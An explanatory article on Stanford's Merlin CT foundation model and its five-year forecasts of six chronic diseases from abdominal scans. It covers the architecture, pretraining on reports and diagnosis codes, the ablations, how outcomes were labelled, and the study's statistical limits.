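# Merlin's prediction of chronic disease from routine abdominal CT scans

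## What is Merlin, and what did the 2026 study report?

Merlin is an artificial intelligence model from Stanford University that reads computed tomography (CT) scans of the abdomen. It processes a whole scan at once, in three dimensions, and researchers can adapt it to many tasks, from outlining organs to drafting radiology reports. Nature published a study of the model on 4 March 2026. The study reported, among other results, that an adapted version of Merlin ranked patients by their risk of a first chronic disease diagnosis within five years, using a single abdominal scan of each patient. The six diseases were chronic kidney disease, diabetes, hypertension, ischemic heart disease, atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease and osteoporosis.

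*Merlin* (Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues, 2024; latest version March 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.757 across the six diseases. AUROC measures how well a model ranks people by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.757 means that if we pick one random patient who later received the diagnosis and one who did not, the model rates the first as the riskier of the two about three times in four.

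### The six diseases

Blankemeier and colleagues chose these diseases because they are common and because early diagnosis leaves time for treatment that helps. The table gives the number of people in the United States with each disease, as cited in the study.

| Disease | What it is | People in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | A lasting loss of the kidneys' ability to filter the blood | 36 million |
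| Diabetes | Blood sugar that stays too high, because the body makes too little insulin or responds to it poorly | 35 million |
| Hypertension | Blood pressure that stays too high | 120 million |
| Ischemic heart disease | Too little blood reaching the heart muscle, usually because the coronary arteries have narrowed | 21 million |
| Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease | Disease caused by fatty plaque in the artery walls, including heart attacks and many strokes | 24 million |
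| Osteoporosis | Bone that has become thin and porous enough to break easily | 10 million |

Several of these diseases can go unnoticed for years. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, and many people learn that they have osteoporosis only when they break a bone. Plaque in the coronary arteries is the usual cause of ischemic heart disease and is also a form of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, so the forecasts for those two categories partly overlap.

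### What a CT scan records

In a CT scanner, an X-ray tube circles the patient while detectors on the far side measure how much of the beam gets through. A computer combines the measurements from all the angles into a stack of cross-sectional images, or slices. Together the slices form a three-dimensional grid, and each cell of the grid (a voxel) holds one number, the X-ray density of the tissue at that point. The unit is the Hounsfield unit (HU):

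$$\mathrm{HU} = 1000 \times \frac{\mu - \mu_{\text{water}}}{\mu_{\text{water}} - \mu_{\text{air}}}$$

Here μ is how strongly a material weakens the X-ray beam. The formula fixes water at 0 and air at −1000. Fat is around −100, muscle is around 50, and dense bone is several hundred or more. Because the scale has fixed points, a CT scan is a set of measurements as well as a picture. Bone that has lost mineral has a lower number, and calcium in an artery wall has a much higher number than the blood beside it.

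An abdominal CT scan can contain more than 300 slices and often takes a radiologist 20 minutes to read. According to *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging*, about 61.5 million people in the United States had 93 million CT examinations in 2023. Scans of the abdomen and pelvis were the largest category, at 30.2 million, ahead of 24.1 million head scans and 20.0 million chest scans. The older estimates that Blankemeier and colleagues use, 85 million scans a year with about a quarter of them abdominal, now look low.

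Doctors order many abdominal CT scans partly because one scan shows the liver, kidneys, bowel, major blood vessels and lower spine together, which helps when a patient's complaint could come from any of them. This fits the Stanford data, in which abdominal pain was the most common group of diagnoses among the scans that the team set aside for testing, with a prevalence of 68%. The number of CT examinations in the United States peaks among people in their sixties, an age at which all six diseases are common.

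### Opportunistic screening

Opportunistic screening means using a scan taken for one reason to look for signs of other diseases or risks. For example, a CT scan taken to check for appendicitis also shows the patient's spine, aorta, kidneys and body fat.

*Methodology for a fully automated pipeline of AI-based body composition tools* cites the World Health Organization's definition of screening as a process for finding people at raised risk within a seemingly healthy population. Ordinary screening, such as a mammography programme, invites these people in for a test. Opportunistic screening uses scans that people have already had for another purpose, so the first step needs no extra appointment or radiation. The paper also lists what software can measure in a body CT: muscle, fat, bone, liver, spleen, kidneys and calcium in the arteries.

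Most earlier work in this field took one such measurement and tested whether it was associated with a later illness. Merlin instead learned to forecast disease from whole scans and records of what happened to the patients afterwards, without anyone specifying which tissue to measure.

### Diagnosis codes, pretraining and fine-tuning

Those records are mostly diagnosis codes. When a patient visits a hospital, staff enter codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) for care and billing. For instance, I10 is the code for ordinary high blood pressure in the tenth edition, ICD-10. American hospitals switched from the ninth edition to the tenth in October 2015. The Stanford scans run from December 2012 to October 2018, so the data contain codes from both editions. There are almost three million codes in total, with 16,553 different values.

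Diagnosis codes are convenient because they already exist in large numbers and nobody has to label the scans by hand. But they are an indirect record of illness, since a code shows only that someone at the hospital entered a diagnosis on a certain date. The disease may have started years earlier, so the date of the first code is best called the recorded onset.

Merlin learned in two stages. The first, pretraining, is general training on a large and varied dataset before the model is adapted to a particular task. The Stanford team used 15,331 scans, the radiologists' written reports on them, and the 1.8 million diagnosis codes from the same hospital visits. The model learned to predict the codes from the scan and to match each scan with its own report. Pretraining took about 160 hours on a single graphics processor, a small amount of computing by the standards of the field. A model trained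 broadly once and then adapted to many tasks is called a foundation model. Merlin is also a vision-language model, because it learned from images and text together.

The second stage, fine-tuning, is further training on labelled examples of one task. For the forecast, the labels recorded whether a patient without a given disease at the time of the scan received a diagnosis code for it in the following five years. The team took these examples from scans not used in pretraining, and no disease had more than 136 positive cases in the training set. Pretraining is meant for situations like this, where a hospital has thousands of scans but only a modest number of patients with a known outcome.

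### What the AUROC measures

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve shows how many true cases a model catches, and how many false alarms it raises, as the threshold for an alarm moves from strict to lenient. The area under it is the chance that the model scores a random patient who gets the diagnosis above a random patient who does not.

Suppose a model scores seven people for their risk of osteoporosis. Three of them later receive the diagnosis, and their scores were 90, 60 and 40. The other four do not, and theirs were 70, 50, 30 and 20. Pairing each person in the first group with each person in the second makes 12 pairs. The patient with 90 outranks all four of the others, the patient with 60 outranks three, and the patient with 40 outranks two. That makes nine pairs in the right order out of 12, an AUROC of 0.75, which is very close to Merlin's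 average. (A tie would count as half.)

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.75 if the model halved every score. A patient therefore cannot learn from it whether a score of 60 means a 60%, 30% or 6% risk. That depends on calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the share of patients who get the disease.

AUROC also differs from accuracy in the everyday sense, and public accounts of Merlin have confused the two. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which helped to fund the work, described the result correctly on the day of publication. NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026) said that when scans from different people were compared, Merlin picked out those at higher risk 75% of the time. Two weeks later, NIH's *Machine learning analysis of CT scans* (2026) reported that Merlin predicted which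 patients would develop the diseases "with 75% accuracy". That would mean Merlin was right about three patients in four, which the study does not show. A useless model can also have high accuracy. If 10 patients in 100 will get a disease, a model that predicts "no disease" for everyone is 90% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5.

A smaller problem is that the NIH announcement puts the rival model at 68%. The rival is presumably the ImageNet baseline, the same type of image network but with starting weights learned from everyday photographs, fine-tuned without Merlin's pretraining. The study reports an average AUROC of 0.71 for that baseline when trained on all the available labels. Merlin's "7%" lead is relative, since its score of 0.757 is about 7% higher than 0.71. NIH may have subtracted seven percentage points from 75, or it may have used the baseline's score with a tenth of the labels, which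 was 0.68. With both models trained on all the labels, the gap is closer to five percentage points than seven.

The 0.757 is a plain average of six separate scores, which ranged from 0.72 for diabetes to 0.80 for osteoporosis. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.743 to 0.772, which the team calculated by randomly resampling its test data 1,000 times and measuring how much the result varied. This interval accounts for chance in which Stanford patients ended up in the test set, but not for how the result might change at a hospital with different scanners, patients or coding habits.

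### Six tasks out of 752

Blankemeier and colleagues tested Merlin on six types of task, which they count as 752 individual tasks. The five-year forecast was one type and made up six of the 752. The other five types were recognising 31 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, from written descriptions; predicting 692 groups of diagnosis codes for the patient's current hospital visit; matching scans with the text of their reports, in two versions; writing a radiology report; and outlining 20 organs.

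Forecasting disease is a different task from predicting the current visit's diagnosis codes, though both use diagnosis codes and are scored by AUROC. Merlin averaged 0.812 on the current-visit codes. Those codes describe conditions that the patient had, or that doctors were looking into, around the time of the scan. Some, such as an enlarged spleen, are already visible in the image. In the forecast, the patient has no code for the disease yet, so one would expect a lower score because the model has to rely on whatever early or indirect traces the scan contains.

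According to NIH's announcement, the team tested Merlin on more than 50,000 previously unseen scans from four hospitals. Of these, 44,098 came from outside Stanford, and the team used them to test whether Merlin could recognise findings in abdominal and chest scans. It did not test the five-year forecast on them.

*Opportunistic computed tomography assessment of bone, muscle, and adipose tissue*, a 2026 review, argues for distinguishing five claims about a measurement: that it is technically feasible, is associated with disease, predicts disease, is clinically useful, and improves patient outcomes. The Merlin forecast is evidence for the third claim. Blankemeier and colleagues suggest that the model could help clinicians identify future disease, but they did not test whether it changed any patient's care.

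### Publication and release

The Stanford group had already tried to forecast several chronic diseases from abdominal CT in a 2022 study, and Merlin's list of six diseases follows that work. Merlin first appeared in a preprint in June 2024. *Merlin* (Blankemeier, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) already reported the forecasting result that made news in March 2026, with the same average AUROC of 0.757 and the same confidence interval as the Nature paper. The Nature paper increased the number of outside clinical scans from 7,000 to 44,098, added chest scans, and compared Merlin with more rival models.

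In the 2024 preprint, the team planned to release its model, code and data after people had checked the scans and reports by hand for anything that could identify a patient. All three are now available. The code is a Python package, *Merlin*, shared under the group's StanfordMIMI account, and it includes a setting for five-year disease prediction. The trained weights are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The page there for StanfordMIMI's *Merlin* still cites the preprint, so the weights were probably public before the Nature paper came out.

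The dataset contains 25,494 scans, each with its radiology report. According to *Merlin Plus*, a companion dataset that adds organ outlines to the same scans, they come from 18,317 patients at Stanford Hospital. Stanford AIMI, the university's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, offers its datasets free for non-commercial research. Blankemeier and colleagues describe the release as scans and reports and do not mention five years of follow-up diagnoses. An outside group can run the forecast on these scans but would also need patient records to check whether it was right.

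## How does Merlin turn a scan into a five-year risk?

Merlin forecasts a new patient's risk from the scan alone, without age, blood pressure or medical history. Diagnosis codes and radiology reports are used only to train the model. Software first converts the scan to a standard size. A neural network then turns it into 2,048 numbers, and a small final layer uses those to compute six scores, one for each disease.

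### Preparing the scan

One CT exam can produce several stacks of slices, for example at different times after contrast dye is injected. Blankemeier and colleagues used the stack with the most slices. In 97% of cases, this stack came from the portal venous phase, roughly a minute after the injection, when the liver and abdominal veins are bright. Dye raises the measured density of blood vessels and organs, so it helps that nearly all the scans share the same timing.

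Scanners also differ in how finely they divide the body. The software therefore resamples every scan to the same grid, with points 1.5 mm apart within a slice and 3 mm between slices, and calculates each new value from its neighbours. It then converts Hounsfield units to a scale from 0 to 1:

$$x = \frac{\min(\max(\mathrm{HU}, -1000),\, 1000) + 1000}{2000}$$

Air becomes 0, water 0.5, fat about 0.45 and muscle about 0.525. Anything denser than 1000 HU, such as a metal hip, becomes 1.

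Finally, the software crops the scan to a central block of 224 by 224 by 160 points, adding blank space where the scan is too small. The block measures 33.6 cm by 33.6 cm by 48 cm and contains about eight million values. Cropping removes tissue, mostly fat, from the sides of patients wider than 33.6 cm, and at this resolution a calcium deposit one millimetre across blurs into its surroundings. Blankemeier and colleagues expect that finer resolution would improve the model.

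Padding can also let a network tell groups of patients apart by the length of their scans. *Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation of 3D Abdominal Vision-Language Model* (Kartika, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapted Merlin to recognise liver cancer at a hospital in Taiwan, at first with Merlin's own preprocessing. The team later noticed that scans with and without cancer differed in their number of slices, so when the scans were padded to a fixed depth, the network could partly separate the two groups by the amount of blank space. They cropped the scans around the liver, stretched them to 160 slices instead of padding them, and published corrected results, which were lower. The five-year forecast uses the original padding, so it would be worth checking for the same problem. The length of a scan depends on why a doctor ordered it, and that reason could well be related to later diagnoses.

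### From eight million values to 2,048

The prepared block goes into a ResNet152, an image network with 152 layers. Each layer slides small filters, which are grids of weights, over its input. A filter outputs a high number wherever the local pattern matches its weights, for example at a boundary between dark and bright. Later layers apply their filters to the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

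Researchers designed ResNet152 for flat photographs, with filters of, say, 3 by 3 weights. To use it on a volume, the Stanford team copied each filter along the third dimension, so that 3 by 3 became 3 by 3 by 3. This method, called "inflation", lets the network start from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, instead of from random numbers. Those weights are useful for scans because a filter that responds to the edge of a cup in a photograph will also respond to the edge of a kidney.

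By the last layer, the block has shrunk to 7 by 7 by 10 positions, with 2,048 numbers at each. Each position corresponds to a cube of the body about 4.8 cm on a side, although its numbers also depend on the surrounding tissue. Merlin then averages over all the positions, the usual last step in a ResNet, to get one list of 2,048 numbers for the whole scan, called an embedding. Training makes the embedding as a whole useful for the model's tasks, but no single number has to represent something a doctor would name, such as bone density or kidney size.

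The image network has about 120 million adjustable weights, based on parameter counts from Kartika and colleagues. Blankemeier and colleagues compared several designs by pretraining each on diagnosis codes and testing how well it recognised the codes of the current visit. ResNet152 had an average AUROC of 0.801, while a Swin Transformer, a newer type of network that compares patches of the image with one another, reached 0.736. Depth mattered much less, since a 50-layer ResNet reached 0.798.

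### Learning from diagnosis codes

Merlin's weights are initially suited to photographs. Pretraining adapts them to CT using two signals. The first is the diagnosis codes from the hospital visit in which the patient had the scan.

The 16,553 codes are too fine-grained to use directly, because many of them describe nearly the same condition. For instance, one ICD-9 code records a history of a blood clot in the lungs, and another records acute heart strain of the kind such a clot causes, but the two may look alike on a scan. The team therefore grouped the codes into 1,692 conditions, or phenotypes, using the PheWAS phecodes, an existing map from medical genetics research. The phenotypes form a tree, and a patient who has a specific phenotype also counts as having the broader ones above it. Each scan gets a list of 1,692 ones and zeros, where a one means the patient had a code for that phenotype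 during the visit.

A layer on top of the embedding gives a probability for each phenotype. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the probabilities are from the recorded ones and zeros. For codes the loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{codes}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[y_k \log p_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-p_k)\Big]$$

Here K is 1,692, y is the recorded label for phenotype k (1 or 0) and p is the network's probability for it. Only one of the two terms counts for each phenotype. If the patient has the code, that term adds 0.11 to the sum when the network gives a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 when it gives 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most.

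Blankemeier and colleagues call training on diagnosis codes weak supervision, because a code describes the patient's health in general and may not correspond to anything visible in the abdomen. This training might still help with the forecast. Some patients already had diabetes or high blood pressure when they were scanned, and a network that has learned what their scans look like could detect fainter versions of the same signs in people without the diagnosis.

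### Learning from radiology reports

The second signal is the radiologist's report. The team used the findings section, which describes each organ in turn, but not the short summary known as the impression. Findings sections in the training data average about 390 tokens (words or pieces of words). A separate network, Clinical Longformer, turns the text into an embedding. The team chose it because 21% of the findings sections are longer than 512 tokens. Clinical Longformer accepts up to 4,096, while common alternatives accept a few hundred at most.

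Both networks finish by producing 512 numbers, so a scan and a report can be compared directly. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Training takes 18 scans and their 18 reports at a time and adjusts both networks so that each scan is more similar to its own report than to the other 17. This is contrastive learning, and the loss is InfoNCE. Kartika and colleagues, who kept the batch size of 18, use a version that averages over both directions of matching, from scan to report and from report to scan:

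$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},\qquad b_i=\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{reports}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\big(\log a_i+\log b_i\big)$$

N is the number of pairs, and s is the similarity between a scan (first index) and a report (second index). The fraction a is the probability that the model matches scan i with the right report, and b is the probability that it matches report i with the right scan. The temperature τ sets how much a small difference in similarity changes these probabilities.

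Three scans are enough to see how this works. Suppose that scan A shows an enlarged spleen, scan B shows fluid around the lungs, and scan C is unremarkable except for calcium in the aorta. Partway through training, the similarities might be these:

| | Report A (large spleen) | Report B (fluid) | Report C (calcium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Scan B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Scan C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

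With τ = 0.1, dividing scan A's similarities by τ gives 5, 3 and 1, and raising e to those powers gives 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7. Scan A's own report accounts for 148.4 of the total of 171.2, so its probability is 87%. The same calculation gives 67% for scan B but only 26% for scan C, because scan C is more similar to report B than to its own. The negative logarithms of these three probabilities are 0.14, 0.41 and 1.35.

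Down the columns, the probability of matching a report to its own scan is 94% for report A, 42% for B and 47% for C, which adds 0.07, 0.86 and 0.76 to the total. The six terms sum to 3.59, and dividing by 2N = 6 gives a loss of 0.60. Assigning equal probability to all three candidates would give a loss of 1.10.

Most of the remaining loss comes from scan C. To reduce it, training has to move scan C towards report C and away from report B, and the only thing that distinguishes report C is its mention of calcium. So the weights change to make the image network respond to calcium in the aorta, which nobody labelled but a radiologist mentioned in the report.

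If it trained only on whole reports, the network could match them to scans using a few conspicuous phrases and ignore the rest. To prevent this, the team split each report into 12 anatomical sections, such as the spleen or the kidneys and ureters. Training alternates between steps that use whole reports and steps that use a single section. In a step on the kidneys, all 18 texts describe kidneys, so the network can't use a large spleen to match a scan to its text.

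The team trained Merlin on both signals together. Pretraining made 100 passes through the 15,331 scans, which came from 11,010 patients. The graphics processor's 48 gigabytes of memory limited the batch to 18 scans, which is small for contrastive learning. With a larger batch, the model has to distinguish each scan's report from more wrong ones, and Blankemeier and colleagues list batch size among the things to improve.

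### Fine-tuning for the forecast

After pretraining, Merlin can estimate which of the 1,692 phenotypes a patient has now and compare a scan with any piece of text. It cannot yet forecast disease, because both tasks concern the patient's current condition. A high score for hypertension at this stage means the scan resembles those of patients whose records already contain the diagnosis.

Predicting five-year disease risk requires fine-tuning Merlin on patients whose later medical records are known. The Python package from Blankemeier and colleagues keeps this prediction separate from its modes for producing embeddings and predicting current phenotypes.

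For this stage the team gave the network six new outputs, or heads, one for each disease. Each head combines the numbers in the embedding into a score between 0 and 1. The target is 1 if the patient received a first diagnosis code for the disease within five years of the scan, and 0 if the patient's records cover the full five years without one.

Many patients fit neither description for at least one disease. Some already had the disease when they were scanned, and others have records that stop too early. Throwing out every such patient would waste a lot of data, so the team masked the unusable labels instead. With a mask m that is 1 for a usable label and 0 otherwise, the loss for one patient amounts to binary cross-entropy over the usable diseases:

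$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forecast}} = -\sum_{d=1}^{6} m_d\Big[y_d\log p_d + (1-y_d)\log(1-p_d)\Big]$$

For example, a woman might already have hypertension at her scan, receive a diabetes code three years later, and have no code for the other four diseases in more than five years of records. Her label is 1 for diabetes and 0 for the other four. The sum leaves out hypertension for her, so her scan trains the model only on the other five diseases.

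Joint training matters because each disease had only 515 to 640 usable scans in the training set, compared with more than 15,000 in pretraining. All six heads share one image network, so a scan that is useful for any of the diseases helps adjust the weights used for the others. That should suit diseases that share causes, such as diabetes and heart disease. It also means that the six forecasts are not independent, and a flaw in the shared network can affect all of them.

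### Which part of the training helped?

Blankemeier and colleagues repeated the five-year experiment with parts of the training left out (ablation). The table shows the average AUROC across the six diseases, first with all the fine-tuning labels and then with a tenth of them.

| Training before fine-tuning | All labels | A tenth of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (random starting weights) | 0.64 | 0.56 |
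| Photographs only (the ImageNet baseline) | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Photographs, then codes | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Photographs, then reports | 0.758 | not given |
| Photographs, then reports and codes (Merlin) | 0.757 | 0.708 |

The biggest single improvement comes from starting with ImageNet weights, which were learned from photographs, instead of random ones. This adds 0.07 when training uses all the labels and 0.12 when it uses a tenth of them. Merlin's own pretraining on Stanford's scans, reports and codes adds roughly another 0.05 and 0.03, respectively. General-purpose filters for edges and textures therefore contribute more to the forecast than Merlin's own pretraining does.

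Merlin's pretraining is still useful because it reduces the number of labels needed. With a tenth of the labels, which included between 9 and 20 positive cases per disease, Merlin did about as well as the ImageNet baseline did with all of them. A hospital that knows few of its patients' outcomes could therefore start from Merlin and have far fewer patients to follow up.

Almost all of that benefit seems to come from the reports. Pretraining on reports alone gave 0.758, and adding 1.8 million diagnosis codes gave 0.757. Codes alone gave 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.74, just below the interval for Merlin. The claim in the study's discussion that training with both signals is better than training with either one therefore does not hold for this task, though it may hold for others. But according to the same discussion, reports account for the vast majority of the gains, and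 codes may not be worth the trouble where they are hard to obtain.

Splitting the reports by anatomy made no difference to the forecast either. With both signals and whole reports, the average was again 0.757. Splitting matters a great deal when a user prompts the pretrained model about a finding, because a short prompt resembles a short section more than a full report, but the forecast doesn't use prompts.

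With few labels, pretraining on codes unexpectedly did worse than no medical pretraining, with an average score of 0.62. Results varied widely by disease. Codes helped for ischemic heart disease (0.75, against 0.67 for the ImageNet baseline), but for hypertension the score fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. These results are too uncertain to conclude that codes do harm. The model had only 11 positive cases of hypertension to learn from, so much depends on which 11 they were, and the confidence intervals do not cover this because the team resampled only the test patients. The table also has no matching result for reports alone, so it does not show whether reports would have done better with so few cases.

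One reason reports would teach the network more than codes is that a report describes what is in the image, while a code may concern something that no abdominal scan shows. Codes also leave out much of what is visible. *Automated detection of underdiagnosed medical conditions via opportunistic imaging* (Aali, Van Veen and colleagues, 2024), a study from the same university, examined 2,674 CT scans of hospital inpatients for three conditions. Where software or the radiologist's report identified a condition, a matching diagnosis code existed for 30.7% of scans with ascites (fluid in the abdomen), 3.2% of those with a fatty liver and 0.5% of those with sarcopenia (loss of muscle).

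Gaps of this size distort the training signal. If only 3 in 100 visible fatty livers have the code, binary cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives an obvious fatty liver a probability of about 3%. The network can still learn to rank fatty livers above healthy ones, but the signal is weak, and most correct detections count as mistakes. Fatty liver often accompanies diabetes, so a forecast could use signs like this.

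Reports are also incomplete, because radiologists concentrate on the question the doctor asked. Blankemeier and colleagues point out that early signs of disease in abdominal scans routinely go unreported. Even so, the ablations suggest that the gain over the ImageNet baseline comes mainly from learning to recognise the things radiologists write about, and much less from learning which diagnoses go with which scans. They don't show which of those things the forecast depends on.

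Another hospital could build such a model by pretraining on scans and reports, which every radiology department has. It would need diagnosis codes only for the few hundred patients used in fine-tuning. The CT model in *Auditable CT Phenotyping Through Report-derived Radiological Observations* (2026) learned this way, by matching scans with reports. It takes a block of the same size as Merlin's but processes the slices one by one before combining them. It was trained on 72,640 pairs of scans and reports, nearly five times as many as Merlin.

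## Who counted as developing a disease within five years?

Blankemeier and colleagues used the dates of diagnosis codes in the hospital's records to determine which Stanford patients had developed a disease. No doctor re-examined the patients for the forecast.

### The labelling rule

The rule compares four dates for each scan and each disease:

- $t_s$, the date of the scan;
- $t_a$, the end of the window, five years after the scan;
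- $t_d$, the recorded onset (the first code), if there is one;
- $t_h$, the date of the last entry in the patient's record.

These dates put every scan into one of four classes.

| Class | Condition | Use in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0: healthy | No code before $t_a$, and records that reach $t_a$ | Negative example |
| 1: progressor | First code between $t_s$ and $t_a$ | Positive example |
| 2: already diagnosed | First code before $t_s$ | None |
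| 3: censored | No code, and records that stop before $t_a$ | None |

Four invented patients show how this works for chronic kidney disease. All had a scan on 1 March 2014, so the five-year window ends on 1 March 2019.

| Patient | First code for kidney disease | Last entry in the record | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | June 2019 | January 2021 | Healthy |
| Ben | August 2016 | December 2016 | Progressor |
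| Carla | May 2011 | March 2020 | Already diagnosed |
| Dev | None | December 2016 | Censored |

Ana's diagnosis code is recorded three months after the five-year window closes, so she is a negative example even though she has the disease by 2019. Ben and Dev both have less than three years of records after the scan. Ben is still a positive example because his records include a code for the disease. Dev has no such code, but he might have been diagnosed with kidney disease at another hospital in 2017, so the team can't use his scan for this disease.

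"Healthy" is defined separately for each disease, so a patient having chemotherapy for bowel cancer can be in the healthy class for osteoporosis. Blankemeier and colleagues say the forecast is for "otherwise healthy patients", which is misleading because the group is largely people in hospital.

Louis Blankemeier, the study's first author, has published *STARR-Labeler*, a program that applies the same dates and classes, although it may not be the exact code used to make Merlin's labels. The user lists the ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes for a disease, and the program searches a table of dated diagnoses for them. The documentation's example uses a five-year window (1,825 days). With the example's settings, a patient with a code dated on the day of the scan counts as a progressor.

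### What the five-year window means

A diagnosis one month after the scan counts the same as one after four years, so the average AUROC of 0.757 doesn't show how far ahead Merlin can predict disease. Healthcare Purchasing News' *NIH-Funded Researchers Develop AI Model to Assess CT Scans* (2026) quotes a description of Merlin as "predicting disease onset years in advance". That may be true for some patients, but the study does not separate them from patients who were diagnosed within weeks.

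The difference could be large. If we split the progressors into early and late diagnoses and compare both groups with the same healthy patients, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$A = w\,A_{\text{early}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{late}}$$

Here w is the share of progressors with an early diagnosis. Suppose 40% of the diagnoses came in the first year, and the model had an AUROC of 0.90 for those and 0.66 for the rest. The overall AUROC would be 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.66 = 0.756, almost the same as Merlin's. A model with an AUROC of 0.756 regardless of the time between scan and diagnosis would have the same overall figure, but it would be much more useful for prevention.

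Diagnoses soon after the scan could well be common here, because patients in hospital have blood tests and see specialists. Some of these patients will already have had the disease when they were scanned, without knowing it. Recalculating the AUROC without everyone who received a diagnosis code in the first year after the scan would show how much the result depends on them. The team already has the dates needed to do this.

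A time-to-event model would make better use of those dates. It predicts how soon something is likely to happen, instead of only whether it happens before a deadline. The best-known kind is Cox regression:

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,e^{f(x)}$$

The hazard h is the rate at which people still undiagnosed at time t receive the diagnosis. The baseline $h_0$ is the same for everyone, and f(x) is a score computed from the scan x. Each time a patient is diagnosed, training compares that patient with everyone still under observation. When Ben receives his diagnosis code in August 2016, Ana and Dev are both under observation without one, so training pushes Ben's score above theirs. Dev is included in every such comparison until his records stop in December 2016, whereas Merlin's rule excludes his scan.

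With an estimate of the baseline hazard, a Cox model can give a patient's risk at one, three and five years, but it might not rank patients better than an ordinary yes-or-no model. In *An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up* (2021), Reps, Rijnbeek and colleagues compared the two methods for predicting liver injury and suicidal behaviour over windows of one to eight years, and found similar AUROCs. A basic Cox model assumes that a high score multiplies the hazard by the same factor throughout follow-up, so the team would still need to check early and late diagnoses separately.

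### The patients and the label counts

The full Stanford dataset, from December 2012 to October 2018, has 25,528 scans of 18,321 patients, slightly more than the public release. The patients' mean age was 54, with a standard deviation of almost 20 years, and 56% were women. 47% were recorded as non-Hispanic white, 15% as Asian and 5% as Black, and 28% had no recorded race or ethnicity.

Most patients were acutely ill or at least under investigation. Across the whole dataset, 37% were inpatients, 35% were emergency patients, and only 16% were outpatients. Another 8% were under observation, which usually means a short hospital stay while doctors decide whether to admit someone. The patients with usable five-year labels may differ from the whole dataset, since they either received a diagnosis or stayed in Stanford's records for five years.

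For the forecast, the team split the scans held out from pretraining into 60% for training, 20% for validation (choosing settings) and 20% for testing. The table gives the study's training counts. The last column is an estimate, calculated by dividing those counts by three.

| Disease | Progressors (training) | Healthy (training) | Share who were progressors | Estimated test set (progressors / healthy) |
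|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 90 | 513 | 15% | 30 / 171 |
| Diabetes | 80 | 474 | 14% | 27 / 158 |
| Hypertension | 111 | 404 | 22% | 37 / 135 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 69 | 518 | 12% | 23 / 173 |
| Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease | 136 | 504 | 21% | 45 / 168 |
| Osteoporosis | 68 | 527 | 11% | 23 / 176 |

The same arithmetic gives the total number of usable scans. If 603 scans for kidney disease are 60% of the total, there were about 1,005. The estimates for the six diseases range from about 860 to 1,070, out of 5,137 held-out scans. So for any one disease, roughly four in five scans were unusable, because the patient already had the diagnosis or the records were too short.

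An earlier Stanford project lost a similar proportion of its scans. In *Opportunistic assessment of ischemic heart disease risk using abdominopelvic computed tomography*, Zambrano Chaves, Wentland and colleagues (2023) predicted heart disease over one and five years. According to the review *Applications of AI in multi-modal imaging for cardiovascular disease*, they had 8,197 scans for the one-year forecast but only 1,762 for the five-year one.

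The estimated test sets seem too small to produce the study's narrow confidence intervals. For osteoporosis, with 23 progressors and 176 healthy patients, the margin on an AUROC of 0.80 should be about ±0.11 by a standard formula, but the published margin is ±0.04. A margin that small would require about eight times as many test scans, more than all the usable osteoporosis scans combined. Either the test set differed from what the 60/20/20 split implies, or the published intervals are too narrow, so both the estimates and the intervals deserve some caution.

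It is also unclear how many different people these scans represent. The 5,137 held-out scans come from 3,667 patients, and the rule labels scans, so one person can count as a progressor more than once. The numbers of patients in the three pretraining groups add up to the total, so nobody whose scan was used in the forecast had also supplied one for pretraining. The study gives only percentages for the forecast's own split. If one patient's scans ended up in both training and testing, the network could do well partly by recognising that patient's anatomy. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues reduced repetition by leaving out scans taken within six months of one they had already included.

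### Missing, late and mistaken codes

How well the labels reflect real disease depends on the codes, and probably differs between the six diseases. For ischemic heart disease there is some reassurance. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues labelled it with ICD-10 codes I20 to I25, which range from angina to old heart attacks, and they cite two earlier studies in which diagnosis codes identified the disease with high sensitivity and specificity. (Sensitivity is the share of true cases that have a code, and specificity is the share of people without the disease who have no code.)

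That result may not carry over to the other diseases. A heart attack usually brings someone to hospital, where staff record it, but high blood pressure and osteoporosis cause no such emergency at first. A patient who never has a bone density test may never get a diagnosis code for osteoporosis.

*Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo, Morse and colleagues, 2024) compared diagnosis codes with laboratory results to measure how much the codes miss. The study covered seven conditions, such as anaemia and low sodium, in one group of adults and two groups of children. The codes had an average specificity of 0.984 but an average sensitivity of only 0.203. The adults were Stanford inpatients, with almost 160,000 admissions between 2018 and 2022. Creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, was abnormally high in 26.1% of these admissions, but only 5.9%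 had a code for acute kidney injury.

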